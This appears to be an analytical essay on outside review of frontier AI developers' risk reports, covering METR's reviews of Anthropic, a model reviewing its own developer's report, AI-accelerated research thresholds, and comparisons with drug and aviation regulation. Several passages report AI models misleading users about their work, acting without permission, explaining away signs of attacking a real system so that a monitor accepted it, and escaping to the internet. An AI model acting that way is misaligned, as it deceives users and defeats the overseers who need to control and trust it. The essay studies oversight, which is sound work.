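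Anthropic gives four arguments for the third new claim, that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Individually, two of the arguments support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion can be valid if the arguments are independent. For example, if a reader starts with a 10 per cent chance of such misalignment and each argument halves the odds, four independent arguments reduce the chance to 0.7 per cent. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if people would have noticed a problem in them, and the same weakness in testing could have hidden it then and now. Like repeated runs of one test, four arguments with a shared flaw might be little better evidence than one, which would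 leave the chance at about 5 per cent.

One of the four limitations the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR had raised this concern in October 2025 and March 2026. Listing a doubt as a limitation is better than overlooking it, but the doubt remains an unresolved defeater until someone works out how much it weakens the conclusion.

METR reviewed the misalignment section first. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's review as questioning the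 methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether the company's records support it. The pilot's mistake about training pressure was discovered because METR could ask for evidence beyond the report, so the October endorsement carries less weight than one based on that kind of access.

### A review written by the model

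The misalignment section also contains the review that Claude Mythos 5 wrote with access to internal documents. A Russian news story, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), gives the fullest account of it. Mythos 5 called the report mostly candid but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. Its third criticism concerned the incident that Anthropic had redacted in full.

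A model can compare a long report with thousands of internal documents faster than any outside team and can read material that Anthropic would not show to outsiders. Its criticisms are useful if they are specific enough to check. A person with access to the records can find out, without trusting Mythos 5, whether the mechanism failed repeatedly.

Its praise is much weaker evidence. Mythos 5 is one of the models whose risk the report assesses, so if it were misaligned, its opinion that the report was mostly candid would be unreliable when accuracy matters most. Anthropic also trained the model, chose the documents and wrote the question. In the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was attacking a real system, and an automated monitor accepted its explanation. A model reviewing its developer's argument could also share that argument's mistakes without intending to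 deceive.

A developer could make such reviews more informative by publishing the full instructions and the result of every run. Otherwise, it could run the review 20 times and publish only the mildest result. It could also give the same documents to a rival's model, if it could do so securely. People should check the possible defeaters that the AI reviewer raises, but should not treat its approval as further support for the conclusion.

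### The threshold that may already have been crossed

In November, METR returned to the report with much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time.

These two findings are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects disaster, so that it has time to prepare. A model can therefore cross the threshold while the danger is still low. But a mistake about the threshold can use up that preparation time.

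METR's judgement drew on its 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, whose report was heavily redacted. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training methods, internal surveys, and records of code output by staff and AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis, so the investigation was not fully independent of the company.

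METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, as measured by the company's index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In its broader conclusions, METR allowed for a true figure between 1.3 and 3.

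The threshold requires progress to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation. The estimate is 1.9, but its interval includes values above and below 2, so the data don't establish whether progress has doubled. Whether the threshold counts as met therefore depends on whether a critic must prove the doubling or the developer must rule it out. Requiring the developer to rule it out suits an early warning better, because a company that waits for proof is likely to respond late.

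The comparison is inexact for two reasons. The estimate covers months after July and includes models that Anthropic finished training in the autumn, so it can't establish what was true on 15 July. Also, *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the threshold as a doubling of the rate of progress before AI assistance, but METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers were already using AI to some extent. The acceleration over an unassisted pace may therefore be larger than 1.9.

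Surveys were again much harder to interpret. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. Progress had only about doubled, so if these figures were even roughly right, most of the extra productivity was not making progress faster. Staff may also have overestimated how much the model helped them. METR treated the survey as one piece of evidence among several, whereas in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying too much on a survey.

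The finding supports METR's objection in May that the February argument ignored substantial acceleration before full automation. By October 2026 people still directed the research, but METR believed they were probably working about twice as fast with AI's help. The omission therefore mattered, although METR had accepted the argument's conclusion for Opus 4.6. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and it several times changed its view of what might slow progress as it received more detailed information.

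Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. After reading the investigation's report and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, though she was describing the autumn and the review was describing July. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

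### Why the reviewers kept agreeing

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's ratings were right, which seems likely for Opus 4 because its abilities were limited. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence for the ratings, just as a decade without a crash is weak evidence for a safety case. Even a critic who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20 a year would expect most years to pass without one.

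Smaller predictions would be a better test, because readers could check them without waiting for a disaster. In the pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic predict its models' performance in advance. Anthropic could also predict how many new incidents a wider search of old records would find, or how often outside testers would discover misbehaviour that its own tests had missed. A company whose reasoning is sound should predict such results well.

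METR also had evidence that Anthropic's reports did not contain. It disclosed this in March and May, so this is the best-documented explanation, at least for those two rounds. Using such evidence is legitimate because readers want the reviewer's best estimate of the risk, but they then learn little from the endorsement about the company's argument. Some of the extra evidence also came from the weeks after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

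Reviewers can separate these questions by giving two verdicts, one based on the report alone and one on everything they know. METR effectively did this in May. A second team could read only the report, without seeing METR's view. If that team rejected the conclusion and METR accepted it, this would suggest that METR's acceptance depended on evidence outside the report, though the two teams could also disagree for other reasons.

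METR's grading of arguments may also favour agreement with the report. In the pilot review, METR called an issue critical only if it was severe enough to affect the report's key conclusion. A reviewer who already believes the risk is low, for reasons outside the report, can find a large gap in the argument and still not call it critical. The grade then measures how much the flaw changed the reviewer's mind rather than how much of the argument holds up without outside support.

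"Low" and "very low" are also easy to agree with, because two people can use the same word for risks that differ severalfold. The threshold for research was defined more precisely, and METR expressed a different view on it. That counts against the idea that METR could never disagree in public with a company whose cooperation it needs. But in November METR also had far better access than in October and was reviewing a different section, so nobody can tell which of these changes explains the different view.

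An experiment could more directly measure reviewers' tendency to agree with a risk report. Each reviewer would receive, at random, one of two versions with the same conclusion, one with the original evidence and the other with that evidence seriously weakened. If both groups endorsed the conclusion equally often, their agreement would not depend on the evidence in the report. A simpler check is to have reviewers write down a numerical estimate of the risk before and after reading the report. If the two numbers are always the same, something other than the report convinced them.

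## Deciding on the evidence

METR's reviews could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model. Anthropic wrote the reports, chose the thresholds and decided how to respond to the criticism. Even excellent evidence gives the public little protection under this arrangement, because how much evidence is enough depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring society, including the developer, $5 billion in total. If the model is dangerous, it will cause $100 billion of damage, of which the developer could pay $10 billion before going bankrupt. The developer breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of danger and society at 5 per cent. In the earlier Bayesian example, the chance of danger was 20 per cent before any testing, 9.1 per cent after one clean result and about 4 per cent after two independent ones. Society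 should therefore wait for the second clean result, but the developer would break even on average by releasing the model untested.

The problem in this example arises even though nobody misreads the evidence. Motivated reasoning makes it worse, because people who want to release a model tend to accept more danger and also to underestimate how much there is.

### How drug regulators decide

Drug companies also test their own products, but in the United States the FDA decides whether they may sell them. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it sends its plan to the agency, which has 30 days to object. The company and the agency normally meet to discuss the design of the large final trials before they begin. The company can ask for a written agreement on a trial's size, main outcome and analysis. The agency can then abandon that agreement only if a serious scientific problem is discovered.

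When the trials end, the company gives the agency the records of individual patients as well as its own summary. The agency's statisticians rerun the analyses, and its inspectors visit some of the clinics. The agency may also ask a panel of outside experts to vote on the evidence. A standard review takes about ten months. If the agency refuses approval, it writes to the company explaining what was missing. The company has to prove its case, so when the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market.

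This default can protect people from dangers that nobody predicted. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, considered the evidence of safety poor and kept asking for more. She first doubted the quality of the data and later worried about nerve damage. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law, requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

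Drug regulation has also had failures. Since 1992, companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its work on human drugs. A company owes the fee whatever the decision and can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so the FDA has less incentive to please companies than the auditors in Gujarat had to please the plants that chose them. But the FDA renegotiates the fee programme, including its review deadlines, with the industry every five years. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data.

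The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, is a more troubling case. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It then analysed further data and found a benefit in one trial but not in the other. FDA officials worked unusually closely with Biogen to interpret these results, while the agency's statistician remained unconvinced. In November 2020, 10 of 11 outside advisers voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

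The agency approved aducanumab the following June on different grounds. The drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which officials considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned in protest, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The officials had no financial stake in the drug, but they had spent months helping to rescue it and knew how badly patients wanted a treatment. Regulators can therefore be prone to motivated reasoning too. But the agency had published the statistician's objections and the advisers had voted in public, so outsiders could see that it had overruled them.

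### When the manufacturer checks for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employed and managed the people who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly.

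Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. According to a congressional investigation published in 2020, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, and investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. Boeing also made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

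The FAA had practical reasons to delegate work to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency did. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all of the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying also became much safer over decades in which the agency delegated heavily. Delegation is most dangerous when a manufacturer's employee holds the one result that would change the regulator's mind. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees do the delegated work and made it illegal to pressure them.

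### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers have less separation than Boeing had, because in most countries no regulator has to approve a model. The nearest substitute has been for a company to bind itself in advance. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to stop.

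The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. This reasoning may well be right, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is of little use. But the same argument could be made against almost any restraint in a competitive industry. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that wants to continue can easily find a rival that seems close behind.

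In late 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay is welcome, but outsiders can't use it to predict what evidence would lead Anthropic to delay training again.

### OpenAI's vetoes and the model it shelved

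OpenAI has moved towards more formal decisions. Under its Preparedness Framework (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), a model that reaches the level called High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who decide. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It hopes such documents will eventually become full safety cases, but doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

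Moving the decision to the training stage makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out before the models involved were released. It also means the company decides before it has paid the full cost of training and has a finished product it wants to sell. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the later decisions about using a model inside the company or releasing it.

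Several senior people, including the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. Developers would also set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop.

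Several vetoes are safer than one, but these reviewers would share an employer, a schedule and much of their information, so they may all miss the same problem. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. The automatic stop may be the strongest item on the list because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to act. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August, under which staff should pause the affected work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

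At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more often dishonest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

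So a bad result can change a developer's decision, but this was an easy case because an assistant that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to use the same base model for later versions, so it gave up relatively little. The test would be harder if customers loved the model and it failed only on a danger they would never notice.

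OpenAI's pauses in training were more expensive. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It paused its most capable models again in September after one of them got limited access to the internet. OpenAI tested its repairs by having AI agents try to break out, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

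By November, OpenAI was reviewing safety before each move from research to internal use and from there to public release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them. The committee is further from the release schedule than the managers are, but the wording does not make clear which decisions must reach it.

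The best argument against relying on all this comes from OpenAI, which complained that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, therefore called for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass set levels of ability. As InfoCom points out, they did not say who would enforce the rules. They also proposed basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

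### What outside rules require

The main external rules differ in who picks the examiner and what happens after a bad result. The table includes drug approval for comparison.

| Rule | Who chooses the outside examiner | What they examine | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Nobody needs to, because the regulator does the review | Whether the trials show that the drug is safe and works | The company may not sell the drug |
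| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The developer, within rules on independence | Whether the developer has complied with the law, and its internal controls | A public summary, and possible penalties if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | AI systems and models, including their compliance with state law | No set penalty, because taking part is voluntary |
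| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody, because the law requires no audit | The state can check the developer's published safety framework and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Compliance, and serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
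| White House accord | The developer | Whether its controls and monitoring work | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

#### Illinois

Illinois is the only American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year to examine its internal controls and its compliance with the state's AI safety law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and access to unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

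These conditions rule out the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois did not adopt the random assignment or central payment that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat.

The audit also has a narrower scope than a safety case. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties under the Act, including that framework. A developer could follow a weak framework and still pass. Because the audit is annual, a model could also be in public use for months before an auditor looks at how the company assessed it.

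The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. No state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026). The FDA would be in a similar position if it received only a company's summary of its own trials.

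#### California and New York

Neither California's earlier law, Senate Bill 53, nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. California has since created a voluntary audit system. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets requirements for the expertise and methods of independent verification organisations, according to the California State Senate. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

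According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards, with procedures for suspending auditors. Even a voluntary system could matter if insurers or large customers required an assessment. Until they do, the developers most likely to volunteer are those that expect to pass.

#### The European Union

The EU's powers come closest to the FDA's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and require access to a model in order to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

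But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, whereas a drug stays off the market until its maker persuades the FDA. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays on the market, because the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. The Commission's powers are also too new for anyone to know how readily it will use them.

#### The White House accord

In the September 2026 accord, six companies promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. The accord imposes no legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI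 accord*. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The board committee is the most useful part, because auditors would report to it rather than to the people who manage the release. But directors have duties to the company, which loses money if it delays the release. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The companies know the technology best, but they would be writing the standards that their own auditors apply.

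### Whether regulators know enough

One objection to giving an outsider the final decision is that governments don't understand advanced AI as well as the companies do. Governments pay lower salaries and have less computing power, and the technology changes before they can enforce the rules they draft. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's knowledge when it certified the 737 MAX, and it didn't fully understand the flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes.

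Judging whether a company has proved its claim takes less knowledge than building the product. The FDA evaluates drugs without inventing them. It makes companies pay for the trials, consults outside experts when its own staff are unsure, and can wait if a submission is confusing. If a regulator can refuse approval, the developer has a reason to explain itself clearly. Otherwise, the developer benefits from the regulator's ignorance, because it can release the model while officials are still trying to understand it. Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a government can hire people able to find real faults in a leading model's safeguards.

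Cotra points out a more serious difficulty, which is that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Drug regulators do have one for judging whether a drug works. Without such a method, someone will still have to decide which models to allow, and a regulator may do no better than the developer, though it would at least not be judging its own work. But it might refuse harmless models for years, and the public would lose their benefits. Regulators tend to get more blame for disasters they allow than for benefits they delay, which biases them towards refusal.

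A ten-month review of each model would also be too slow, because the next model would often be released before the review ended. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could instead review only large increases in ability, or agree on the tests before training begins and receive the results as they arrive. The FDA already does something similar when it discusses a trial's design years before it sees the final data.

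### Whether review becomes paperwork

Critics also expect mandatory review to produce documents rather than safety, as it did for the Nimrod. The Illinois audit looks vulnerable to this because auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and no such standards exist yet for catastrophic risk from AI. Auditors may instead check what they can verify, such as whether the company published its framework on time and whether the right person signed each form.

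Dull checks can catch important failures. Anthropic missed a gap in filtering on its contractors' platforms. An auditor who asked for a sample of filter logs from every platform would probably have found the gap, because the contractors' platforms had no logs, but one who accepted a written statement that the filters were running would have missed it.

A regulator could also check whether its reviews have any effect by counting how many delayed a release, narrowed a safety claim or made a developer repeat a test. A low count could mean that the reviews were a formality, or that developers had become careful because they expected them, as the Gujarat plants did when they cut their emissions. To find out which, the regulator would have to repeat some of the audits itself. In Illinois, it would first need the right to read the full reports that developers already have to keep.
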